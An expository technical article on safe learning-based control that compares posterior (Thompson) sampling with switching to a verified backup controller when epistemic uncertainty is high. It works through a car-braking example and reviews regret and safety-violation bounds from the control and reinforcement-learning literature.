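# Using a controller's uncertainty to switch to a verified backup instead of sampling its actions

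## Controllers, uncertainty and what a safety certificate says

A controller is a program or device that repeatedly measures a physical system and chooses the next command to send to it. Examples are cruise control and the software that keeps a drone level in wind. Engineers traditionally derived controllers from equations of motion. Many now train them, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more reward. Training can produce controllers that nobody knows how to write by hand, but there is usually no proof of what a large neural network will do in conditions its training data did not cover. Some learned controllers can estimate how uncertain they are because of gaps in their data. Two designs use that estimate, and they differ in what anyone can prove about the result.

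### The closed loop and the two designs

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that affect what happens next, and an action is a command from the controller. For a car approaching an obstacle, the state is the remaining distance and the speed, and the action is how hard to brake. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write the plant as $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where the next state depends on the present state $x_k$, the action $u_k$ and some noise $w_k$. Each action changes the state that the controller measures next, so the plant and controller form a closed loop, and safety is a property of the whole loop.

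The designer also has to specify which states are acceptable, and not every acceptable state is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a car driving at a wall. The constraint set holds every state in which the car has not hit the wall, even one where it is two feet away at 100 miles per hour and certain to crash. The safe set is smaller and holds only states from which the loop stays inside the constraint set from then on. If $v$ is the speed towards the wall, $d$ the remaining distance and $b$ the hardest deceleration the brakes can deliver, the car needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, so the largest safe set is the states with $v^2/2b \le d$. Its boundary depends on $b$, so a designer who is unsure of the brakes is also unsure which states are safe.

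The first design is posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. The controller keeps a probability distribution over the models of the plant that fit the data so far. It draws one model at random from this distribution, acts as if that model were true, records what happens, updates the distribution and draws again. While many different models still fit the data, the draws vary widely and so does the controller's behaviour, which produces informative data. As data accumulate, the draws become more similar.

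The other design uses two controllers. A capable performance controller, usually a learned one with no safety proof, runs the plant most of the time. A simpler backup controller has a proof that it keeps the plant safe from any state in a stated set, called the recoverable region. A fixed rule, called the trigger, determines when the backup takes over, and a high estimate of ignorance is one of the conditions that can activate it. Without the uncertainty signal, this is the long-established Simplex architecture, which Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still propose in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* as the runtime layer for vehicles and drones that use large pretrained models. Fisac and Akametalu (2017) describe an early version with the signal in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. Their safety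 controller intervenes when the computed guarantee requires it and when new observations reduce confidence in that guarantee. The design needs both a backup and a condition for switching to it, so an alarm alone does not qualify, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the plant or its surroundings that more data would not remove. A car controller's uncertainty about whether the road ahead is slippery is epistemic, because the road's condition is a fact that the controller lacks. Its uncertainty about the gust that will hit the car in two seconds is, for practical purposes, aleatoric.

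Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as missing knowledge depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone with a coin's full physical state could predict a toss better than chance, even though the coin toss is the standard example of pure chance. Engineers deliberately change what counts as chance when they add a sensor. A rain sensor, for example, lets a controller partly predict variation in braking that would otherwise look random.

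Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more of the same data may not reduce epistemic uncertainty, which textbooks often define as the part that more data would remove. In Young's construction, a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and observations can be taken in two places. All the training data come from the first place, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit. At the second place, the label equals the bit. A million observations from the first place leave a forecast for the second at even odds, while a single observation from the second place reveals the bit.

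Braking is close to a real example. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) explains that a vehicle can generally observe the available friction between tyre and road only when its tyres reach the limit of their grip. In gentle driving, the way tyre force rises with a small amount of slip gives a faint signal, but Ojala describes it as noisy and not always tied to the friction coefficient. In *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop*, Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) simulated an estimator that used only the driver's own inputs. It tracked the friction in use well but never narrowed its range for the maximum friction, which an emergency stop depends on. One hard stop would reveal that maximum, but extreme braking is unacceptable in ordinary driving. A controller can therefore have a lot of experience and still be uncertain about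 its most important parameter when an emergency comes.

The posterior is the probability distribution over models after taking the data into account. For a short list of candidate models, it is easy to calculate by multiplying each model's prior probability by the probability it gave to the observed data, then rescaling the results to sum to one. For smooth unknown functions, a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions, gives formulas for the mean and standard deviation at every state and action. The posterior cannot be calculated exactly for large neural networks, so the common substitute is an ensemble of several networks trained separately for the same task, whose disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves its safety theorem for Gaussian processes but uses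 an ensemble for high-dimensional problems, where the evidence for safety is experimental.

### The three parts of a certificate

Here, a certificate is a proof that the closed loop stays safe under stated assumptions. This differs from regulatory certification, which Hobbs and colleagues define as determining whether a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards for its class. Every certificate has a property, a set of assumptions and a quantifier. For the car, a complete certificate might read: "For every starting state with $v^2/2b_{\min} \le d$, every performance controller and every road on which full braking achieves at least $b_{\min}$, the car never reaches the obstacle, provided that the trigger acts in time and the measurements of speed and distance are exact." The property is "never reaches the obstacle", the quantifier is the repeated "every", and the rest is assumption,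 including the existence of a known $b_{\min}$.

A safety certificate depends on its assumptions. Vignola and colleagues state that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions on the unknown dynamics. Theirs include Gaussian noise, a known bound on how far the true plant departs from a prior model, and at least one policy that is safe for every plant within that bound. If the real plant lies outside the bound, the theorem does not apply, and nothing in the mathematics reveals this. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that absolute guarantees require the verification model to over-approximate both uncertainties. For example, a proof that allows for gusts but assumes dry asphalt does not cover driving in rain.

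Quantifiers cause quieter mistakes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, study a shield, a component that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces those without a safety proof. Suppose that the check wrongly passes any given bad action with probability 5%. That sounds like a 5% risk, but a performance controller may propose another action after each rejection. If all the candidates are bad and the errors are independent, ten tries get one through with probability 0.40, and fifty tries with probability 0.92. The sound statement puts the probability outside: with probability at least 95%, the whole set of permitted actions contains no bad one. On that footing Wan and colleagues prove that

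$$P(\text{a violation at some step up to } T) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta$$

for every performance controller, even a hostile one or one that somebody replaces halfway through. Here $\alpha_t$ bounds the probability that the permitted set at step $t$ contains a bad action, and $\eta$ is the residual risk in the proof done at design time, which covers the backup. The bound is strong in what it ranges over and can still be empty in practice, because the per-step risks add up. With $\alpha_t = 0.001$ and ten decisions per second, the sum reaches 1 after 100 seconds of driving.

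### Always, probably, or rarely in total

"Safe" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a common mistake to treat them as one. An episode here means one run of the task, such as one drive.

"Always safe" means that the state stays in the safe set at every step, for every disturbance that the assumptions allow. This requires the disturbances to be bounded. Gaussian noise is unbounded because it gives some probability to disturbances of any size. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend probabilistic methods where engineers cannot enclose the errors in a bounded set.

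"Safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ per episode" means

$$P(x_t \in C \text{ for all } t = 0, \dots, T) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta,$$

where $C$ is the set of acceptable states. The words "for all $t$" sit inside the probability. If they sit outside, the promise covers each step separately and is much weaker: a loop that is safe with probability 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps gets through the episode with probability 0.37 if the steps are independent. The same thing happens one level up. With $\delta = 0.01$, a fleet that drives 1,000 episodes should expect up to ten unsafe ones, and at that rate its chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000.

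Many learning algorithms instead bound the expected total cost of an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, with a suitable choice of cost, such a bound can imply the probability constraint, but the two are not equivalent. Suppose the cost is the number of steps spent outside $C$. A controller that leaves $C$ for 100 steps in one episode out of 100 has the same expected cost, 1, as a controller that leaves it for a single step in every episode. The theorem of Vignola and colleagues also bounds an average. It guarantees with high probability that the expected cost stays under its limit in every episode, but individual trajectories can still be unsafe.

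"Few violations in total" describes a long sequence of episodes. For each of $K$ episodes, take the amount by which the controller's expected safety score fell short of its limit, or zero if it did not fall short, and add these amounts up. The guarantee is that the total grows more slowly than $K$, so the average per episode tends to zero. Some older results let good episodes cancel bad ones, a weakness that *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) identified. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can then have a total of zero while being unsafe every second episode. They prove that, without cancellation, the total for a widely used family of algorithms is at most of order $K^{0.93}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the resulting bound on the share of episodes with a violation above a given size halves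 only when the number of episodes grows about 20,000-fold.

An always-safe loop also meets the other two standards, but neither of those implies the other. A fixed $\delta$ lets unsafe episodes keep accumulating in proportion to use, while a slowly growing total allows a crash in each of the first hundred episodes. Müller and colleagues explain that they stop at "most episodes" because, in an unknown environment and without further assumptions, an algorithm can learn that an action is unsafe only by trying it. That may be tolerable in a simulator, but a car needs one of the stronger guarantees, and its designer has to find assumptions that justify it.

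### The braking example

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Full braking gives a constant deceleration $b$ of 4, 6 or 8 m/s², with posterior probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The brakes act instantly and the controller measures speed and distance exactly, so only $b$ is uncertain. This uncertainty is epistemic, since $b$ has one true value on this road. The spread is plausible, because the three values correspond to friction coefficients of roughly 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 when divided by the acceleration of gravity, and Sullivan and colleagues cite a range of 0.3 to 0.9 for wet roads alone.

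After braking over a distance $s$, the squared speed is $v^2 - 2bs$. It reaches zero at $s = v^2/2b$, which is $200/b$ metres when $v = 20$.

Controllers commonly replace the posterior with its mean. For example, the filter of Sullivan and colleagues keeps 10,000 weighted guesses and outputs their weighted average as its estimate. Here the mean is 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 28.6 m. A controller using this mean holds its speed until 28.6 m remain and then brakes fully.

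| True deceleration | Probability | Stopping distance | Outcome if braking starts at 28.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.1 | 50 m | hits at 13.1 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 0.3 | 33.3 m | hits at 7.6 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 0.6 | 25 m | stops with 3.6 m to spare |

The car hits the obstacle with probability 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Averaging the stopping distances instead of the decelerations gives 30 m, which does not help because any braking point from 25 m up to just short of 33.3 m fails in the same two cases. A mean weighs errors in both directions equally, even though their consequences differ. According to Sullivan and colleagues, overestimating friction leads to a collision, while underestimating it reduces the driver's trust in the system.

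The controller therefore has to respond to the spread of the posterior as well as its centre. Drawing $b$ from the posterior once per approach lowers the collision probability to 0.27. A rule that switches to full braking with 50 m left lowers it to zero, as long as 4 m/s² is the worst case.

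## Sampling from the posterior: what it achieves and what it guarantees

Posterior sampling goes back to a 1933 article in which William Thompson asked how likely it is that one unknown probability exceeds another, given a sample from each. Malcolm Strens brought it to reinforcement learning in 2000. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2020), in *Bayesian model predictive control*, combined it with model predictive control, which many industries already use. Their algorithm starts from a prior over the plant's parameters, based for instance on production tolerances. At the start of each episode, it draws parameters $\theta_e$ from the posterior. It runs the controller optimal for $\theta_e$ until the episode ends, then updates the posterior by Bayes' rule.

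### Why a random draw explores

Suppose a building has a new cooling unit that uses exactly 1.0 kWh per hour and an old one whose consumption is uncertain, with a normal posterior of mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.3. A controller that uses the posterior mean never runs the old unit, so it learns nothing more about that unit. A sampling controller draws a value below 1.0 for the old unit with probability 0.25, so it tries that unit in about one episode in four. If the measurements then narrow the standard deviation to 0.1 around the same mean, the probability drops to 0.02. The controller picks each option with the posterior probability that it is the best one, so it explores while the posterior is wide and mostly stops once further trials would add little information.

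The usual yardstick for such a learner is regret, the total reward it loses compared with a controller that knew the true model. Regret looks impossible to analyse, because nobody knows how well the best controller would have done on the true plant. Posterior sampling has a neat way round this. Given the data, the true parameters $\theta$ are distributed according to the posterior, and $\theta_e$ is a draw from that same posterior, so the two have the same distribution. Write $V(p, c)$ for the expected reward of an episode when the plant has parameters $p$ and the controller is optimal for parameters $c$. Then $V(\theta,\theta)$ and $V(\theta_e,\theta_e)$ have the same average, and the expected regret of one episode is

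$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\theta,\theta) - V(\theta,\theta_e)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[V(\theta_e,\theta_e) - V(\theta,\theta_e)\big].$$

The right-hand side compares the reward that the drawn model predicts for a controller with the reward that the same controller earns on the true plant. These can differ only if the drawn model mispredicts rewards or states, and each misprediction also provides data that corrects the posterior. Large regret therefore cannot persist for long without the posterior narrowing. This argument assumes that the true plant is a draw from the designer's prior.

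### The braking example again

The same property explains the collision probability of 0.27. The controller draws a deceleration once per approach and brakes at the last point from which a car with that deceleration could still stop in time.

| True deceleration | Draws 4 m/s² (probability 0.1) | Draws 6 m/s² (0.3) | Draws 8 m/s² (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² (0.1) | just stops | hits at 11.5 m/s | hits at 14.1 m/s |
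| 6 m/s² (0.3) | stops 16.7 m short | just stops | hits at 10 m/s |
| 8 m/s² (0.6) | stops 25 m short | stops 8.3 m short | just stops |

The car hits the obstacle whenever the drawn value exceeds the true one, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.27. This is lower than the mean model's 0.4 but still unacceptable for a car. The drawn and true values differ with probability 0.54, and because they have the same distribution, the draw is too high in half of those cases.

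With a continuous posterior, where exact ties have probability zero, the collision probability is therefore one half. Collecting more data makes the impact gentler but leaves this probability unchanged. Sampling alone does not bias errors toward the safe side, so a sampler that has to respect a limit needs a safety margin from another source.

Drawing more often makes failure less likely. Suppose the controller redraws every 0.1 s, which is every 2 m, with one of the draws at exactly 50 m. It brakes if the drawn stopping distance is at least the distance left, keeps the brake on once applied, and brakes at 25 m whatever it has drawn. If the true value is 4 m/s², only the draw at 50 m can stop the car in time, and it fails to do so with probability 0.9. If the true value is 6 m/s², a draw of 4 at any of the nine points from 50 m to 34 m stops the car in time, and all nine draws fail with probability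 0.9⁹, or 0.39. The total probability of failure is 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.9⁹, about 0.21. The improvement has little to do with sampling and comes from holding the brake, which makes the car act on the most pessimistic of many draws. As draws become more frequent, the controller approaches the fixed rule of braking at 50 m, but it still brakes slightly late and at a point that depends on chance.

### Bayesian model predictive control

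*Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2020) adds the missing margin and works out what it guarantees. At every time step, model predictive control (MPC) measures the state, uses a model to plan a sequence of actions, and applies only the first. In the Bayesian version, the model is sampled from the posterior for each episode.

Let the acceptable states be those with $g(x) \le 1$. A plan made at time $t$ has to satisfy, at each later step $k$,

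$$g(x_k) \le 1 - \delta_{k-t} + \rho_k, \qquad \rho_k \ge 0.$$

$\delta_{k-t}$ tightens the constraint, and it stays the same or grows at later steps of the plan, where prediction errors have had longer to build up. For example, with a temperature limit of 100 degrees and $\delta = 0.05$, the controller plans for at most 95. The slack $\rho_k$ softens the constraint, since a poorly sampled model may allow no plan that satisfies it. The objective penalises slack by $c_1\rho_k + c_2\rho_k^2$, with $c_1$ large enough that the planner uses it only as a last resort. Softening guarantees that the optimiser always returns an answer, but not that a safe action exists. Other MPC designs keep a verified fallback plan available at every step.

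For linear plants with polytopic constraints and suitable rewards, the expected regret $CR(N)$ over $N$ episodes of $T$ steps is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\sqrt{TN}\,\left(n_\ell\,\sigma_R + n^{3/2}\sqrt{n+m}\;\sigma_F\,L_V\right),$$

where $n$ and $m$ count the states and inputs, $n_\ell$ the reward parameters, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_F$ measure the noise in the rewards and in the plant. The total grows like $\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many episodes halve the bound on the average.

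The problem is $L_V$, which measures how sharply future reward can change when the state changes a little. The proof multiplies it by a fixed factor at each step, so if that factor is above 1, $L_V$ grows geometrically with the length of the episode. A factor of 1.1 compounds to about 14,000 over 100 steps. For nonlinear plants, Wabersich and Zeilinger give sufficient conditions for a finite $L_V$, which they say are difficult to verify.

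The safety result follows from the regret bound by a short argument. If the state leaves the acceptable set, the slack must exceed $\delta_0$, the smallest tightening, so the penalty is more than $c_1\delta_0$. Mean rewards lie between $-c_R$ and $c_R$ at every step, so an episode can make up at most $2Tc_R$ of this elsewhere. If the designer chooses

$$c_1 \ge \frac{2Tc_R + c_\delta}{\delta_0}$$

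for some positive $c_\delta$, every unsafe episode costs at least $c_\delta$ in regret. There can then be only as many unsafe episodes as the total regret pays for:

$$N_{\text{unsafe}} \le \left\lceil CR(N)/c_\delta \right\rceil.$$

Increasing $c_\delta$ cannot make this bound arbitrarily small, because a larger $c_\delta$ requires a heavier penalty, which raises the regret through $L_V$. The bound on the number of unsafe episodes is of order $\sqrt{N}$, so the bound on their share falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, not as $1/N$, the rate the paper gives. A bound of $10\sqrt{N}$, for example, would be uninformative for the first 100 episodes, and it would take 100 million episodes to bring the bound on the share down to one in a thousand.

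The theorem counts an episode as unsafe when the constraint fails in expectation, so noise can still push the state over the limit in an episode that counts as safe. The theorem also assumes that MPC with the true parameters would meet the tightened constraint with an expected slack of zero. Since slack is never negative, it would have to be zero with probability one. Both of the paper's experiments use Gaussian noise, which generally rules that out.

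Those experiments were simulations, each repeated 100 times, that compared the sampler with MPC using the posterior mean. In the first, the controller had to keep 100 thermally coupled cooling units below a temperature limit while using as little energy as possible. The newer units had known efficiency, while the older ones had uncertain efficiency that was worse on average. Both controllers kept the units below the limit throughout, and sampling cut cumulative regret by almost 50% because it sometimes tried older units that turned out to be efficient.

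In the other task, a drone had to find the most informative place to observe while flying through strong winds that varied with altitude. It had to stay within a maximum range, above a minimum altitude and within 30 degrees of pitch and roll. In the early episodes, the sampler violated these constraints more than the posterior-mean controller did. Its later episodes were safe and its total regret levelled off, while the posterior-mean controller's kept growing.

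The cooling result is the best case for sampling because the unknown that mattered was efficiency, and a wrong guess about it wasted energy without overheating anything. In the drone task, the controller was also uncertain about the wind, which could carry the drone out of bounds. A designer choosing between the two methods should probably first ask which of these cases the plant resembles. More recently, Vignola and colleagues demonstrated learning on robot hardware with a sampler that enforces the constraints on many drawn models at once, starting from a policy already known to be safe.

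### Linear plants and the initial stabilising controller

Theorists have studied posterior sampling most closely on the linear-quadratic regulator, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. The problem has no constraints, but a poor controller can still fail badly by letting the state grow without limit. A controller that prevents this is called stabilising.

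An early result showed that regret, averaged over plants drawn from a known prior, grows on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ time steps. Abeille and Lazaric (2017), in *Thompson Sampling for Linear-Quadratic Control Problems*, sought a stronger guarantee for one fixed plant without any prior, but could prove only a bound of order $T^{2/3}$, and only for plants with a single state and a single input. Ignoring constants, over a million steps $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

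The gap came from conflicting requirements on how often to redraw the model. The proof relies on optimistic draws, which are models whose best achievable cost is lower than the true plant's. When an optimistic model turns out wrong, the extra cost appears as a prediction error and the controller learns from it. A pessimistic draw can add a lot of cost and reveal little, so the controller should redraw often. But every change of policy also adds regret, and Abeille and Lazaric could balance the two effects only at $T^{2/3}$ regret.

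A proof of $\sqrt{T}$ regret for scalar plants existed by 2018. Kargin, Lale and colleagues extended it to any number of dimensions in *Thompson Sampling Achieves Õ(√T) Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (2022) by showing that, after enough exploration, at least about 16% of draws are optimistic. Their algorithm keeps each drawn policy for a fixed number of steps and, in an initial phase, adds random noise to the actions in every direction.

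According to a comparison by Kargin and colleagues, methods that act on the best current estimate also reach $\sqrt{T}$, so sampling does not improve the rate here. Those methods, however, need a stabilising controller at the start. The sampling algorithm starts without one, and as a result the proof limits the size of the state during the initial phase only to order $(n+d)^{n+d}$ for $n$ states and $d$ inputs. With four states and two inputs, that is 46,656 before constants.

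In 200 simulated runs of a Boeing 747's longitudinal flight control, each 200 steps long, the average regret was 4.58 × 10⁷. Over the best 95% of runs it was 1.43 × 10⁵, about 320 times smaller. The largest state norm averaged 1,230 over all runs and 107 over the best 95%. A few runs in which the state blew up account for most of both overall averages, and regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is compatible with all of them. An initial stabilising controller is therefore well worth having for an aircraft. It already resembles a backup controller, although stability alone does not keep the state within limits.

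The guarantees are weaker beyond linear plants. *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (2025) treats a broader class, but its bound on average regret includes a constant term, so the bound does not approach zero over time. Later work on linear plants adds safety constraints. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) obtains $\sqrt{T}$ regret for safe learning, and *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) proves that each constraint holds at each step with probability at least $1-\delta$. This per-step guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee that the constraints hold throughout an episode with the same probability.

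### Constraints under a sampled model

An obvious fix is to let the sampler choose only among actions that meet the constraint, but whether an action meets it depends on the model used to check. TS-ASC, the algorithm in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (Daulton, Singh and colleagues, 2019), uses the same sampled model to check the constraint and choose the action. It was built at Facebook to choose the upload quality for a user's video, where higher quality makes the upload more likely to fail. An action passes if its predicted reliability is at least $1-\alpha$ times that of the existing policy, with both predictions taken from the same sampled model.

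In live tests, every setting of ordinary Thompson sampling reduced reliability, while many settings of TS-ASC improved both quality and reliability. On synthetic problems, TS-ASC still broke the constraint occasionally. Daulton and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the draw, and they offer no theoretical guarantee. One variant of an older method checked each decision against confidence bounds and never broke the constraint, but it hardly departed from the existing policy. Another variant applied the constraint to the running total and violated the per-decision limit more than 40% of the time at the looser settings.

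TS-ASC looks like a sensible compromise for video uploads, but it would change nothing in the braking example. The sampling car already stops in time under its drawn model, so all its actions pass the check, including those that lead to a collision in 27% of approaches.

Safe PSRL, from Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, does have a theorem. It handles problems with finitely many states and actions, in which the expected cost of an episode should stay below a limit $\tau$. Each episode the algorithm draws a model and finds the policy that maximises reward minus a price times cost. The price rises when the drawn model predicts a cost above a tightened limit $\tau - \epsilon_k$, and $\epsilon_k$ shrinks as the episode number $k$ grows. If $C_k$ is the true expected cost of the policy in episode $k$, the result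 is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k - \tau)\right] = O(1),$$

so the total stays below a constant however long the learning continues. The reward regret is of order $\sqrt{K}$. The algorithm does not need to know a safe policy, only a cost level below $\tau$ that some policy can achieve on every model in the prior.

This is stronger than a total that keeps growing, but the sum is signed, so a cautious episode can cancel a dangerous one. The constant can also be very large. Its leading term is $C''(H-\tau)$, where $H$ is the episode length and $C'' = 80H^3|S|^2|A|/(\tau-c_0)^2$, with $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and achievable cost $c_0$. In effect, the bound allows a violation of $H-\tau$ in each of the first $C''$ episodes. For the paper's test problem, a streaming buffer with 11 states, two actions, $H=10$, $\tau=5$ and $c_0=1$, $C''$ is about 1.2 million, three times the 400,000 episodes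 in the experiment.

In practice the algorithm did far better than its bound. Kalagarla and colleagues scaled $\epsilon_k$ down by a factor of 20 to avoid excessive caution, and after a few early policies that broke the limit, nearly all episodes satisfied it. The theorem does not cover these settings, so the evidence for this performance is experimental.

A sampled model may also have no policy that meets the constraints. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2023) handles this case by running a uniformly random policy until the next draw. This does not harm the regret analysis, because it happens only during an early period of order $\sqrt{T}$ steps. But it is a very poor fallback for a physical plant, because the controller responds to evidence of a bad model by acting at random.

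*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) studies repeated one-step decisions with linear rewards and constraints, and totals the violations without letting safe rounds offset them. With high probability, its algorithm has no violations if it is given one safe action in advance. The algorithm computes an action from randomly perturbed estimates, then moves it towards the known safe action until safety is assured. Without a known safe action, zero violations cannot be achieved, and an earlier lower bound shows that either the regret or the total violation must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$.

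### From a total to the next episode

Could a designer use a bound on total violations as a certificate anyway? A certificate for the next episode has to limit the risk of that episode, given the data so far:

$$P(\text{episode } N+1 \text{ is unsafe} \mid \text{data from the first } N) \le \delta.$$

A bound on the total does not determine how it is spread across episodes, so the next few may account for all of it. An operator also cannot work out how much remains by counting the failures so far, because the theorems bound expected totals, often with unknown constants. There is good reason to expect the failures to be concentrated in the early episodes, because a sampler varies its behaviour most while the posterior is wide. This is why the drone broke its limits early and Safe PSRL needed a few episodes to settle.

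The braking car is an extreme case. One full stop reveals the deceleration, so every later approach on the same road is safe. The expected number of collisions is then 0.27 whether the car makes 1,000 approaches or a million, which is an excellent total by the standards of this literature. All of that risk falls on the first approach, rather than being spread over 1,000 approaches at 0.00027 each, and it returns when the car moves to a new road.

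A total limits only the average risk per episode. If an episode is picked at random from the first $N$, the chance that it is unsafe is at most the total divided by $N$, which may be what an insurer wants to know. The same limit would apply to the latest episode if there were a proof that the risk never rises from one episode to the next. None of the theorems above includes such a proof, and on a real plant it would no longer hold once the weather changed or a part wore out.

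The best argument for sampling is that not exploring has risks too. Vignola and colleagues note that a purely greedy controller may explore too little. The drone that followed the posterior mean never stopped losing reward. In the streaming test, the competing algorithm that began from a known safe policy relied on it for so long that its regret grew almost linearly for much of the run. Too little exploration can also be unsafe, as it is for the car that has only ever braked gently before an emergency.

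That reply is sound against a controller that never learns, but it does not show that learning has to put the plant at risk. A car that brakes fully at 50 m measures its deceleration just as well as one that brakes at 25 m, without hitting anything. Gangrade and Saligrama prove something similar for their one-step problems, where a learner with a known safe action keeps regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with no violations. The regret bound grows by a factor of $1 + \Delta/\Gamma$, where $\Delta$ is the reward lost by playing the safe action instead of the best one and $\Gamma$ is the safe action's distance from the limit. With $\Delta = 0.5$, the factor is 11 when $\Gamma = 0.05$ and 2 when $\Gamma = 0.5$.

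## Measuring epistemic uncertainty and checking that the signal can be trusted

A controller that switches to a backup when it lacks data needs a number that rises wherever its predictions are badly wrong. Designers usually get that number from a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network, an ensemble, or an ensemble with randomized prior functions. Of these, only the Gaussian process has a general theorem bounding the actual error, and that theorem depends on an assumption that nobody can check from data alone.

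### Four ways to compute the signal

A Gaussian process starts from a kernel $k(x,x')$, the designer's assumption about how strongly the unknown function's values at two points vary together. After measurements at $n$ points with noise variance $s^2$, the variance at a new point $x$ is

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top (K_n + s^2 I)^{-1} k_n(x),$$

where $K_n$ holds the kernel values between the measured points and $k_n(x)$ those between $x$ and each of them. With one measurement and a prior variance of 1, this comes to $1 - c^2/(1+s^2)$, where $c$ is the correlation with the measured point. For $s^2 = 0.04$, the variance is 0.22 at a nearby point with $c = 0.9$ and 0.99 at a distant one with $c = 0.1$.

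The standard error bound covers every point at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for all } x,$$

where $f$ is the true function and $\mu$ the posterior mean. Because "for all $x$" sits inside the probability, a certificate can use this bound. The multiplier $\beta$ depends on the noise, the data and an assumed limit on how rough $f$ is relative to the kernel. If the real function is rougher than that, the bound no longer holds.

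The variance depends on where measurements were taken but not on the measured values. If a car's brakes suddenly perform much worse than predicted, the poor performance changes the predicted mean but not the variance, unless the designer refits the kernel. The exact calculation also takes time proportional to $n^3$ for $n$ measurements, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long.

A Bayesian neural network puts a probability distribution on the network's weights. Large networks use an approximation of this distribution, such as a mean and a variance for each weight. That doubles the number of parameters, and each decision requires running the network several times with different sampled weights. *Position* (2025) notes that the choice of prior becomes quite arbitrary in large networks. At practical network sizes, these approximations have no bound like the one for Gaussian processes.

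An ensemble is simpler to build. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual definition of its disagreement. If $M$ networks predict the next state as $f_1(s,a), \dots, f_M(s,a)$ and $\mu(s,a)$ is their mean, the disagreement is

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert f_m(s,a) - \mu(s,a)\rVert^2.$$

An ensemble of $M$ members requires $M$ training runs and $M$ evaluations per decision. Young analysed what the variance across members measures in two extreme training regimes. In one, a linear model with more weights than data points is trained by gradient descent from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$. At an input $x$, the variance across members is $\alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$, where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that the training inputs leave undetermined. If the true weights come from a normal prior with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$.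 The ensemble then ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty, but its variance is off by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, where $\alpha$ is a training setting unrelated to the plant.

At the other extreme, training determines a single best forecast, so all ensemble members converge to it and their disagreement vanishes, whatever the true epistemic uncertainty. In Young's experiment with eight networks, the disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats during training, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

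Randomized prior functions keep the members apart on purpose. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used them for a simulated truck on a motorway. Member $k$ estimates the future reward of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$Q_k = f_k + \lambda\,p_k.$$

Both terms are outputs of neural networks that take $s$ and $a$ as inputs, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. The network $p_k$ has random weights that stay fixed while $f_k$ is trained. Where data are plentiful, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$, so the members' estimates agree. Elsewhere, their estimates differ because each member has a different random network. Running the method requires evaluating an ensemble plus one fixed network per member.

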